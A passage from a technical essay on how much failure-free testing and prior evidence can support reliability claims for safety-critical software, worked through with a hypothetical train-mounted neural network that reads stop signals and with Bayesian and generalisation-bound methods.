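The 2003 edition of the railway standard EN 50129 recommended far less, a million operating hours and at least two years' experience, as evidence of high confidence at SIL 3 and 4. A million failure-free hours give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. Schäbe and Braband, who quote the recommendation, note that the standard did not explain it.

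### Are the trials independent?

The zero-failure rule treats testing as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure. Daniels and Tudor argue that most software does not behave like this, because it stores values from one run to the next. They describe a program with a 16-bit counter that returns to zero after 65,535, so the program works correctly 65,535 times and then fails with certainty. The rule would have given an upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ just before that failure.

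Ladkin (2022) objects in a reply, *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, that Daniels and Tudor never defined a trial. A trial needs a known starting state, an input and an outcome that counts as success or failure. His example is the device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It waits for a signal to stay high for a set time, issues the shutdown command and then resets all its memory, so no run can affect the next. The program with the counter would also qualify if it were reset before each run, and then the fault would never appear.

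Ladkin seems right about the mathematics. When engineers apply his advice to the signal reader, the natural trial is one approach to one stop signal, from the first image to the moment the train passes it. If the network carries information from image to image, they must clear that information before each approach.

Resetting the network does not make the approaches independent, because the light and weather persist from one train to the next. Suppose trains arrive in groups of ten, so close together that all ten approach a signal in the same light and get the same result. Then 30 million approaches contain only 3 million independent trials, and the upper bound is 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit.

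In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) found that a test's result can depend on whether it counts individual scans or whole recorded sequences. They tested networks that detect cars in laser scans from two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, aiming to show that the share of false detections stayed below a limit in conditions such as rain. Because successive scans from one drive resemble each other, the researchers counted each recorded sequence as one unit. Neither dataset had enough sequences to test any of the target limits. Counting individual scans gave definite verdicts in several cases, but those verdicts assume that the scans are independent, which they are not. The study measured only false detections, but the same counting problem applies to missed ones.

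### Do the test inputs match those in service?

A bound holds for the mixture of inputs in the test. Ray and Thakkar, who also calculate that a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires three billion failure-free runs, point out that the calculation assumes the tester knows the distribution of inputs exactly. If the tester has estimated it from data, the bound must also account for the error in that estimate.

Even very small gaps in test coverage matter at these rates. Suppose one stop signal in a million is of a type that never appeared in the tests, and the reader always misses that type. This alone causes misses at a rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit, however many tests the reader passed on the other types.

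*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a similar example from conventional software. A particular combination of inputs switches some programs into a maintenance mode, in which they stop performing their safety function. The operating records omit this mode because the maintainers consider it irrelevant to normal use. If the combination occurs occasionally in a new application, the program will fail there despite a perfect record.

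The Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight in 1996 for a related reason. Its engineers had reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 accelerated more strongly sideways, which pushed a number in the software beyond its permitted range. For illustration, Schäbe and Braband assume that the unit worked without error on all 116 missions that Ariane 4 flew between 1988 and 2003. At about an hour per mission, that record would be far too short for any SIL. A much longer record would not have helped either, because no Ariane 4 flight could have produced the input that caused the failure.

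Adding more units does not replace calendar time either. If 10,000 trains carried the signal reader, they would meet 30 million stop signals in five months but might never run in snow. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin replies that the date is an input, and that nobody can claim confidence for an input the tests never included. This defends the statistics, but it means engineers have to know which inputs matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stopped working properly when assessors jammed satellite positioning signals, even though its developer had deliberately avoided using them.

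### Does someone notice every failure?

Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected. If observers notice only a fraction d of the failures, a clean record limits only the rate of noticed failures, and the bound on the true rate is 1/d times as high. If half of the signal reader's misses go unnoticed, the same bound requires 82 years without a noticed miss instead of 41.

In service, another safeguard can hide a miss. If train protection stops the train, the event may look like an ordinary brake application. To find such misses, the railway would need to compare the reader's output with a separate record, perhaps from the interlocking, of which signals were at stop as each train approached. A single false report of failure adds 24 years to the signal reader's test unless someone can show that it was false.

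With recorded images, the check depends on the people or programs that label them. If a person overlooks a stop signal against low sun and labels the image as empty, a reader that misses the same signal will appear to be correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They expect confidence to be limited instead by doubts about the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are right. They also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing stops being useful at a fixed figure such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it.

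### Why testing restarts after a fix

A bound applies to the version that was tested. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each fault repaired. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to show new faults in its next 10,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a bad fix could raise the failure rate by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. Schäbe and Braband likewise say that a component with a corrected fault usually counts as a different component. The case for restarting the test count is stronger still for a trained network, because retraining may change every weight, whereas a programmer can often show that a correction affects only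 a few lines. For example, a reader retrained to handle low sun may behave differently in rain.

Suppose the signal reader misses its first signal in year 10 of the test. The railway could retrain it and restart the test, finishing in year 51 if there are no more misses. Or it could leave the reader unchanged and allow for one failure, finishing in year 65 if there are no more misses. If the first miss came in year 30, retraining would push the finish to year 71, while the unchanged reader would still finish in year 65. The two options take equally long if the first miss comes in year 24. This comparison ignores the danger of keeping a known fault in service, and it assumes the original plan included the option of continuing after a failure.

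Restarting the test with each new version also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If a team tests ten successive versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes a 95% test is 40%. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions have failed as well as whether the latest one passed.

Reliability growth models, an alternative to restarting, use the times between successive failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest repair. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the predicted time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing each one lowers the failure rate less.

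Butler and Finelli extrapolated this kind of trend to their flight target, using data from an experiment on six programs. For the first program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. The figures for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates go far beyond the data, but they make it hard to believe that growth models could avoid the long tests.

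### The objection to "plugging in the numbers"

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because assessors kept meeting developers who wanted to calculate a SIL by putting their operating hours into the formula. In their main example, a client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system and has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours. The least strict end of the SIL 3 band requires only 3 × 10⁷ hours, so the logs appear to be more than sufficient.

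The formula for hours assumes that the chance of failure in the next moment does not depend on what has happened so far. In his 2015 paper, Ladkin shows how an operating system can break this assumption. Failure is almost impossible in the first few microseconds after startup, but it is certain within the next few microseconds if the system has entered a sequence of steps that leads inevitably to a crash.

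The client could instead count each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial. But a run may last for months, and its input is everything the system received in that time, including when it received it. Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that the same input sequence ever occurs twice. They require future inputs to have the same distribution as the recorded ones, and they can't see how anyone would demonstrate this. Counting runs would also leave far fewer trials, since 10⁸ hours divided into month-long runs gives only about 140,000.

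If their demand means that the recorded sequences themselves must recur, it seems stricter than the mathematics requires. The rule needs past and future inputs to come from the same distribution, and a sample can represent a distribution without containing most of its values, as an opinion poll represents people it did not question. Schäbe and Braband take a more relaxed view on these grounds. They cite a theorem that failures from many rare, independent faults, triggered at random in a stable environment, together approach a Poisson process (one with a constant failure rate and no memory), even if the individual faults follow other patterns. They accept conditions that hold only approximately, provided that assessors check them.

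The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how often real operating records meet its conditions. Even Schäbe and Braband require a representative environment, similar components, and complete records of failures and hours of use, so neither side would accept a total of hours alone.

The formula suits the signal reader better than an operating system, because each approach is short and has a definite result. The number to enter is the count of independent approaches to stop signals, not the hours the trains have run. The two totals match in the invented fleet because its trains meet one stop signal an hour. On a line where trains meet one every ten hours, 30 million operating hours would include only 3 million approaches, and the upper bound on the probability of a miss per approach would be 10⁻⁶.

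## Can earlier evidence and expert judgement reduce the testing?

The signal reader's 41-year test doesn't use evidence from before it starts, such as how carefully the supplier built the network or how earlier versions performed. An assessor can include this evidence in a Bayesian analysis by choosing a prior that reflects it, instead of the flat prior that Littlewood and Strigini used. The risk is that the resulting failure-rate bound then depends mostly on the prior rather than on the test results.

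### How much of the answer comes from the prior?

Updating multiplies the prior weight on each failure probability p, written f(p), by the chance of passing n demands, then rescales the weights so that they total one:

f(p | n failure-free demands) = (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp

Most of the weight on high failure probabilities shifts to low ones. The assessor still has to choose the prior f, and statisticians often use a beta distribution because it is easy to update. The Beta(1, b) prior is proportional to (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, which is the distribution an assessor who began with equal weights would have after b − 1 failure-free demands.

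Suppose an engineer guesses that the signal reader misses one stop signal in 27 million and picks the Beta(1, b) prior with that average. The guess counts for as much as 27 million failure-free signals, or 37 years of fleet operation. The fleet then needs only another 3 million failure-free signals, about four years' worth, to reach a 95% probability that the miss rate is within its limit.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can specify a complete prior accurately. People judge probabilities well when they predict often and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure probabilities.

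### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) begin *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* with the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Its protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in that figure made it safe to treat the true rate as one failure in 1,000 demands.

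Conservative Bayesian inference was developed to find out when such reasoning holds. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, for example 99% confidence that the failure probability is below some value y. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Before any testing, an assessor may think there is a probability x that a component's failure probability is above y. The assessor must then allow for the worst case, in which the component always fails if its failure probability is above y and fails with probability y if not. The expected failure probability in that case is x + y − xy. To treat the failure probability as 10⁻³, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure that it is no higher than 10⁻⁴.

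Testing quickly lowers the worst-case expected failure probability, because a component that always fails cannot pass even one demand. If an assessor is 99% sure that the true failure probability is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, the worst-case expected value falls from about 0.0105 to 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands. But it never drops below 5 × 10⁻⁴, because the worst prior puts no weight on lower values. To claim a lower value, the assessor must state a further belief. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to argue that a simple program may have no faults at all than to put a number on an extremely small failure probability.

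### A worked case with 90% belief in perfection

The probability of perfection is the chance that a program will never fail in a particular operating environment, however long it runs. Suppose an assessor puts it at 90% and says nothing about the other 10%. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior places that 10% on a single failure probability q. After n failure-free demands, the expected failure probability is

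0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ)

A large q would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and a tiny q does little harm, so the worst value for 1,000 demands lies in between, at about 1.04 × 10⁻³. A component with that failure probability has a 35% chance of passing the test, and the formula gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

This figure is the probability that the next demand fails, averaged over two possibilities. After the test there is a 96.2% probability that the component is perfect and a 3.8% probability that it fails about once in 960 demands. A 95% upper bound is a limit that the failure rate is below with 95% probability. It has a different worst prior, which places the 10% just above the claimed limit. The same belief and the same 1,000 demands support a limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 19 times the average. The zero-failure rule, which uses no prior, gives 3.0 × 10⁻³.

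For the signal reader, the choice between these quantities changes the length of the test by almost a decade. With 90% belief in perfection, 393,000 failure-free signals would bring the expected miss probability down to 10⁻⁷, and the fleet meets that many in six and a half months. A 95% bound of 10⁻⁷ would take 7.5 million signals, or ten years. The shorter test leaves a 3.8% chance that the network misses one signal in 380,000, which is 26 times the limit. This fault would affect all 100 trains or none. The expected value doesn't show that risk, so the bound seems the better basis for approval.

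### Perfection as an explanation of certification

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the probability of perfection to explain how certification by development method could support a failure target. What reviews and code analysis can provide is confidence that no faults remain. If that confidence is P, and a faulty program fails each demand with probability q, then

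probability of surviving n demands = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows, so it holds for the lifetime of a whole aircraft fleet. The second term needs evidence from operation, but flight tests before certification may provide only about 1,000 flights. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers in effect approve the first six months with a small fleet, then use that experience to support the next six months with a larger one. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that after a failure-free year, the chance of another with the same fleet is at least 80% if the prior belief in perfection was 50%, and more than 95% if it was 90%. A railway could introduce the signal reader gradually too, but approval for the first few trains would depend almost entirely on the prior.

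Testing does little to strengthen the belief that a program is perfect. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) considers an assessor who is 90% sure that a program is perfect and 5% sure that its failure probability is above 10⁻³. In the worst case, even endless failure-free testing raises the 90% only to 94.7%, because no test can distinguish a perfect program from one that almost never fails. If the assessor also assumes that the remaining belief follows a smooth, single-peaked beta curve, 10,000 failure-free demands raise the belief in perfection to 99.3%, but the improvement beyond 94.7% comes entirely from that assumption.

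### Can a learned component be perfect?

Engineers can reasonably believe that a small learned decision rule is perfect. For example, a decision tree trained on past departures might use eight yes-or-no inputs to decide whether a train may leave a platform. These inputs have 256 possible combinations, so engineers can write down the right answer for each and check that the tree gives it. The remaining doubt is whether those answers are right and whether the inputs are accurate. If the rule also uses speeds and distances, engineers cannot list every case, but a proof may still support the belief that the rule is perfect.

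An image network would be perfect if it never missed a stop signal anywhere in its operational domain, but the probability of that should be close to zero. Nobody can define the right answer for every image, and in some images low sun hides the lamp completely. Developers also usually know of images that their network gets wrong, and one genuine miss within the domain rules out perfection. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that if the assessor has stated only a probability of perfection, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of surviving future demands to zero, regardless of how many demands the software has handled correctly.

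An assessor of an image network could instead state how confident they are that its failure probability is very low. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle whose developers are 90% confident that it has at most 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per mile. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸, they need about 75 million failure-free miles, a quarter of what the zero-failure rule requires. The table applies the same calculation to the signal reader, with prior confidence that its miss probability is at most 10⁻⁹.

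| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁹ | Failure-free signals needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁷ | Years of fleet running |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.7 million | 41 |
| 80% | 15.7 million | 22 |
| 90% | 7.5 million | 10 |
| 94% | 1.9 million | 2.7 |
| 95% | none | 0 |

An assessor's prior confidence is useful only between 50%, which does not reduce the testing, and 95%, which assumes the conclusion. It is hard to see what evidence would justify that much confidence in an image network. Even a million independent failure-free test approaches would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate, which is 3,000 times the rate the assessor must already believe the network achieves.

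### How much more testing after a failure?

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied a planned test of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If all failure probabilities are treated as equally likely before testing, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most 10⁻³. The regulator wanted the software to be repaired after any failure and the full test repeated. It considered this cautious because the software got no credit for its successes before the failure.

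Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the full test after a failure can be too lenient. One failure raises the total requirement from 4,602 demands to 6,635, so if the software fails on demand 1,000, it should complete 5,635 more without failure, which is more than a full repeat. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, 2,033 more are enough.

They prefer to state the target as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 demands. This also takes 4,602 failure-free demands, but one failure raises the total to 9,229, so the next test is always longer than the original. For continuous operation with r failures in t hours, the corresponding formula is

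probability of t₀ more failure-free hours = (t / (t + t₀))ʳ⁺¹

At high confidence, each failure adds roughly the length of a failure-free test to the time required. If the signal reader's target were a 95% chance of reading the next 1.58 million stop signals without a miss, a failure-free test would still take 41 years. One miss would extend it to 83 years, compared with 65 under the rule for an upper bound.

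Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This assumption is cautious if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright concede that it does not allow for a repair that introduces a worse fault.

Giving every failure probability equal weight is also less neutral than it looks. Salako and Muhammad kept only the total weight that this prior gives to each of three ranges, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and assumed the least favourable distribution within each range. The number of failure-free demands needed for the 46-demand target rose from 4,602 to 46,861, and the total needed with one failure rose from 9,229 to 52,320. With a higher upper boundary, a single failure can make the target impossible to demonstrate, however much testing is done.

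### Carrying evidence over to a retrained network

Salako and colleagues note that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much worse. But they do not count old experience in full, and they require the assessor to state a confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

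In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) relate their analysis of software replacement to a rule in French railway law that resembles GAMAB. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version's failure probability is at most 10⁻³ and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Without tests of the new version, its worst-case expected failure probability is 0.11, mostly because of the 10% doubt about the change. After 1,000 failure-free demands, this falls to 1.04 × 10⁻³, but further failure-free demands can never bring it below 10⁻³.

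Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the assessor's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the new version is certainly no worse. An improvement might turn a version that fails one time in ten, which a short test would expose, into one that fails one time in a thousand, which the same test could miss. In one of their examples, the old version has an expected failure probability of about 10⁻³. After 100,000 failure-free demands, the worst case for the new version is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, while reusing the old beliefs gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁵.

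The formulas of Salako and colleagues show roughly how much testing the signal reader could avoid. Suppose the old network has run for ten years without a miss, and the assessor is 90% confident that each version meets 10⁻⁹ and 95% confident that the retrained version is no worse than the old. The retrained network then needs about 5.2 million failure-free signals, or seven years' worth instead of ten. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the retrained network is no worse, the old record does not reduce the testing.

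That confidence should reflect how often similar changes have made systems less reliable. With hand-written software, engineers can at least count the repairs that introduced new faults. But at miss rates near 10⁻⁷, nobody has enough data to tell whether a past retraining raised or lowered the rate. Developers would have to rely on error rates from test images, which can fall while the rarest misses become more frequent.

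*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers the easier case of an unchanged self-driving vehicle that moves from winter to summer conditions. For each season, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the failure probability per driving scenario is at most 10⁻⁴, and is 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the summer failure probability is at most 10⁻³ is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Each winter scenario therefore counts for about an eighth of a summer one, and evidence from before a network was retrained is unlikely to count for more, since this vehicle was unchanged and moved to easier conditions.

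### Evidence from similar products

A supplier may also cite earlier products from the same development process as evidence. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats each product as a random draw from all the products the process could produce, and uses the products' records to estimate how often the process produces a perfect one. In a simplified example, every imperfect product fails once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is initially 95% confident that the process produces perfect products at least 90% of the time.

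Ten products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduce the doubt to 2.1%. Increasing the testing to a million failure-free demands per product leaves the doubt at 2.1%, because after 10,000 it was already almost certain that each product was perfect. Fifty products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduce the doubt to 0.05%.

Few railway suppliers will have fifty comparable products. Perfection is not credible for image networks, so the argument would also have to be about low miss rates, and estimating those takes far more testing of each product. Successive networks are not independent draws if the supplier trains them on largely the same images. If those images contain no signals in heavy snow, all the networks may have the same weakness, and many earlier products would add little to the evidence from one.

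## How can a failure bound be attached to a trained network?

Prior beliefs about an image network give little support for a bound on its failure rate, so the bound has to come mainly from the network's results on data. Because the network always gives the same answer to the same image, we first have to define "failure probability" for it.

### Where the chance comes from

The chance lies in which images arrive. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines the failure probability of a fixed network as the share of wrong answers in an endless sequence of inputs, drawn as they occur in service:

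failure probability = Σ 1(x) × Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs. Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The weights determine 1(x), and the operational profile determines Pr(x).

Suppose the signal reader misses stop signals in only two conditions. The sun is directly behind the signal in 6 of every 100 million approaches, and a branch covers the lamp in another 3. The miss probability is 9 × 10⁻⁸, just within the limit of 10⁻⁷. If the railway moves the trains to a line where the sun is behind the signal twice as often, the miss probability rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, over the limit.

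Machine-learning researchers arrive at the same quantity from another direction. They score each answer with a loss function and call the average loss over future inputs the generalisation error. Under the zero-one loss, a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0. If y is the correct answer for input x, the average is

Σ 1(x) × Pr(x, y) = Σ 1(x) × Pr(x)

The left-hand sum runs over all pairs of inputs and correct answers. Summing Pr(x, y) over the answers gives Pr(x), so the left-hand sum equals the failure probability defined above. Pai proves this for networks that choose between two answers.

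Any theorem that bounds the generalisation error under this loss therefore bounds the failure probability. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using such bounds in the hazard analysis and comparing the result with the tolerable hazard rate (THR). They consider this more ambitious than current practice for conventional software.

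The error should be averaged only over the relevant inputs, which for the signal reader are approaches to signals at stop. If only one approach in a hundred is to a signal at stop, a network that misses a tenth of stop signals adds only 0.1 percentage points to its overall error through those misses.

### A share of the random-failure budget

EN 50129 counts only random hardware faults towards the failure rate. Braband and Schäbe propose counting a learned model's errors towards it as well. They reason that the model's behaviour can be predicted only statistically, so an assessor should treat its errors as random failures.

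Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number. In signalling, the number might describe the colour of a lamp, with red on the left and green on the right. They assume that the numbers in each group follow a normal distribution. The classifier calls a lamp green if its number is above a threshold z. The dangerous error is to call a red lamp green, which has probability

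α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation for red lamps and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Engineers have to estimate m and σ from a sample, so they replace each estimate with the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. Each of these two limits has a probability γ of being wrong.

At SIL 1, a function that rarely receives a demand may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm:

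0.05 = α + 2γ

The engineers choose α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. If they knew m and σ exactly, they could put the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for red lamps. With a sample of 100 red lamps, the pessimistic limits on m and σ raise the threshold to about 2.56 sample standard deviations above the sample mean. The classifier will mistake more green lamps for red as a result, and more trains will stop needlessly.

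Adding 2γ is cautious, because it treats the model as certain to fail whenever a limit is wrong. At strict targets, this caution greatly increases the evidence needed. An ordinary 95% bound leaves a doubt of 0.05, which is 500,000 times the signal reader's limit of 10⁻⁷. If that limit had to cover both the miss probability and the doubt about it, even the best split between the two would require about 200 million failure-free signals, or 275 years of fleet running instead of 41.

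The proposal seems sound for the average failure rate, but engineers cannot treat the errors like hardware faults in every calculation. For example, the formula for two processors that check each other does not hold if both run the same network.

### An open research challenge

Braband and Schäbe admit that their example is academic, since they assume that the true distributions are normal. They end with a harder problem, in which someone receives a set of points on a plane, each in one of two classes, and knows nothing about the process that produced them except that the decision is safety-related. They ask which assumptions would let that person make a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard, and how anyone could check those assumptions in practice. They think that if nobody can solve this, at least some kinds of learning algorithm are unusable for safety.

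In 2021 Siemens set this problem as a student competition. An assessor chooses a region of a square and a probability distribution, draws points from it, and labels them red inside the region and green outside. A safety expert trains a classifier on these points and must give an upper bound on the probability that the classifier mislabels the next point. Siemens suggested that 10⁻³ or lower could be enough for some safety-related uses, but that safety-critical uses need far lower values. The rules made the task easier by guaranteeing correct labels and classes that do not overlap.

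The problem is still hard because the region can have any shape. Suppose the assessor hides a small red island inside a green area, and one point in 10,000 falls on it. A sample of 10,000 points has a 37% chance of missing the island, and then no training method could reveal it. Without assumptions about the shape, 10,000 points cannot support a 95% bound below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, however good the classifier is. Assuming a minimum island size would allow a tighter bound. That assumption might be plausible on a plane, but it is hard to say what would justify it for camera images.

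### Training data or a held-out test set

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) distinguishes test-set bounds, which use examples that played no part in choosing the classifier, from training-set bounds, which use the same examples to choose the classifier and to judge it.

The test-set bound is the exact binomial bound used for any other component. It assumes that the test examples are drawn independently from the conditions in service and that the developers fixed the classifier without knowledge of those examples. It does not depend on the network's size or design. Langford calls the bound essentially perfectly tight because, for most error rates, it is wrong almost exactly as often as δ allows.

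A training-set bound must account for the fact that training picks a network because it does well on those examples. The simplest way is to make the bound hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are N of them, ln(N/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in the zero-failure rule. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 2 to the power of 8,000,000 possible settings. Showing a failure rate of at most 10⁻³ would then take 5.5 billion training examples without an error, compared with 2,995 held-out ones.

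Than and Phan (2025) obtain much better training-set bounds in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. They divide the space of images into 200 regions, and their bound is the training error plus an allowance that depends on how the training images are spread over those regions. They applied it to 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The test errors were between 12% and 30%, and the bounds were between 30% and 56%. For a given division into regions, the allowance is the same for every network. The best division gave an allowance of 26.5 percentage points, so even a network with no training errors would get a bound of 26.5%.

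Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, get closer to the test error by holding out a fifth of the training data at a time. They train a second network on the rest and measure three things:

- how often a simple rule gets the held-out images wrong, when it labels each image like its nearest neighbours in the second network's last layer
- how often the second network disagrees with that rule
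- how often the second network disagrees with the deployed one, which they measure on further images without labels

The deployed network can be wrong only if one of these things happens, so the sum of the three rates, with allowances for sample size, bounds its error. The table compares some of these results with a test-set bound calculated from the same networks' test errors. All bounds are at 95% confidence.

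| Task and network | Source | Test error | Bound without test labels | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), ResNet-18 | Göring and colleagues | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.75% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet-50 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.7% |
| Photographs (ImageNet), ConvNeXt Large | Than and Phan | 15.6% | 30.3% | 15.9% |

The last column assumes that there are 10,000 test images for the first two tasks and 50,000 for ImageNet, and that nobody used them to choose the network.

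These networks make far too many errors for signalling, but the methods would still give different bounds if the networks made none. If all three rates that Göring and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 were zero, their formula would still give a bound of about 0.5%, whereas a test set of 10,000 images without an error gives 0.03%.

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) found that an exact binomial test-set bound gave better guarantees than PAC-Bayes training-set bounds on artificial tasks with 30 to 60 examples. Scarce data should favour training-set bounds, because holding out examples for a test set leaves too few for training. PAC-Bayes bounds apply a smaller penalty when the trained result stays close to a guess fixed before training, and the researchers tuned both the guess and the form of the bound to the tasks. With this tuning,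 the PAC-Bayes bounds matched a commonly used approximate test-set bound, but not the exact one.

Kaindl and Kramer conceded in 2020 that the bounds for deep networks were still wrong by orders of magnitude. Newer bounds are far better and can help engineers understand why a network performs well or badly. But for a target failure rate such as 10⁻⁷, a held-out test set is the only one of these methods worth considering.

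### Why Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for rare failures

Many machine-learning texts replace the exact binomial calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, which is easier to use. For n independent examples it gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

To get a margin of ε above the observed error, the tester needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's formula requires about 1.5 million examples. If none of them fails, the tester can claim a failure limit of 10⁻³, but the exact rule supports the same claim after 2,995 examples without a failure. The gap widens as the limit gets stricter, because Hoeffding's formula divides by the square of the margin. For the signal reader's limit of 10⁻⁷, it requires 1.5 × 10¹⁴ signals, five million times as many as the exact rule.

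The inequality is valid, but it has to hold for any outcome between 0 and 1, including one as unpredictable as a coin toss. A coin toss has a variance of 1/4, while an event with probability 10⁻³ has a variance of about 10⁻³, so the inequality gives a looser bound than necessary for rare errors. For common errors, it is only slightly looser than the exact method. In Langford's example of a weather forecast that is wrong on 38 days out of 100, the inequality puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact method puts it between 30% and 47%.

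Langford also warns against using the average error plus or minus two standard deviations as a bound. When a test finds no errors, the observed standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound is zero regardless of how many examples were tested. For safety work this is worse than Hoeffding's inequality, because it can understate the true error rate.

### Pai's airport-sign detector

Pai works through each step from a safety target to a sample size, using the example of an aircraft braking system that uses a network to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing. If the system confirms a sign, it alerts the pilots. They are still the main safeguard, so the target is fairly mild. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

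The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. Seven missed images therefore mean a missed sign. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of missing the sign = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This meets the target exactly when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which brings the probability of missing a sign down to 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target.

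The test must then show that the true miss rate per image is not much higher than the measured one. Pai takes half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1 as the tolerance, which is 0.012, and allows a probability of 10⁻³ that the measured rate is further off than that in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality in its two-sided form gives

n = ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393 independent images

The inequality is less wasteful at a miss rate near 10% than for rare failures. The normal approximation to the binomial, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would need about 7,000 images.

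### Are twelve images twelve trials?

The 12 images come from one camera moving towards one sign. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers the system's 85-metre detection range in 5.5 seconds. After subtracting time for the pilot to react and brake, the system has little more than one second to take all 12 images, so glare or dirt will usually affect several of them.

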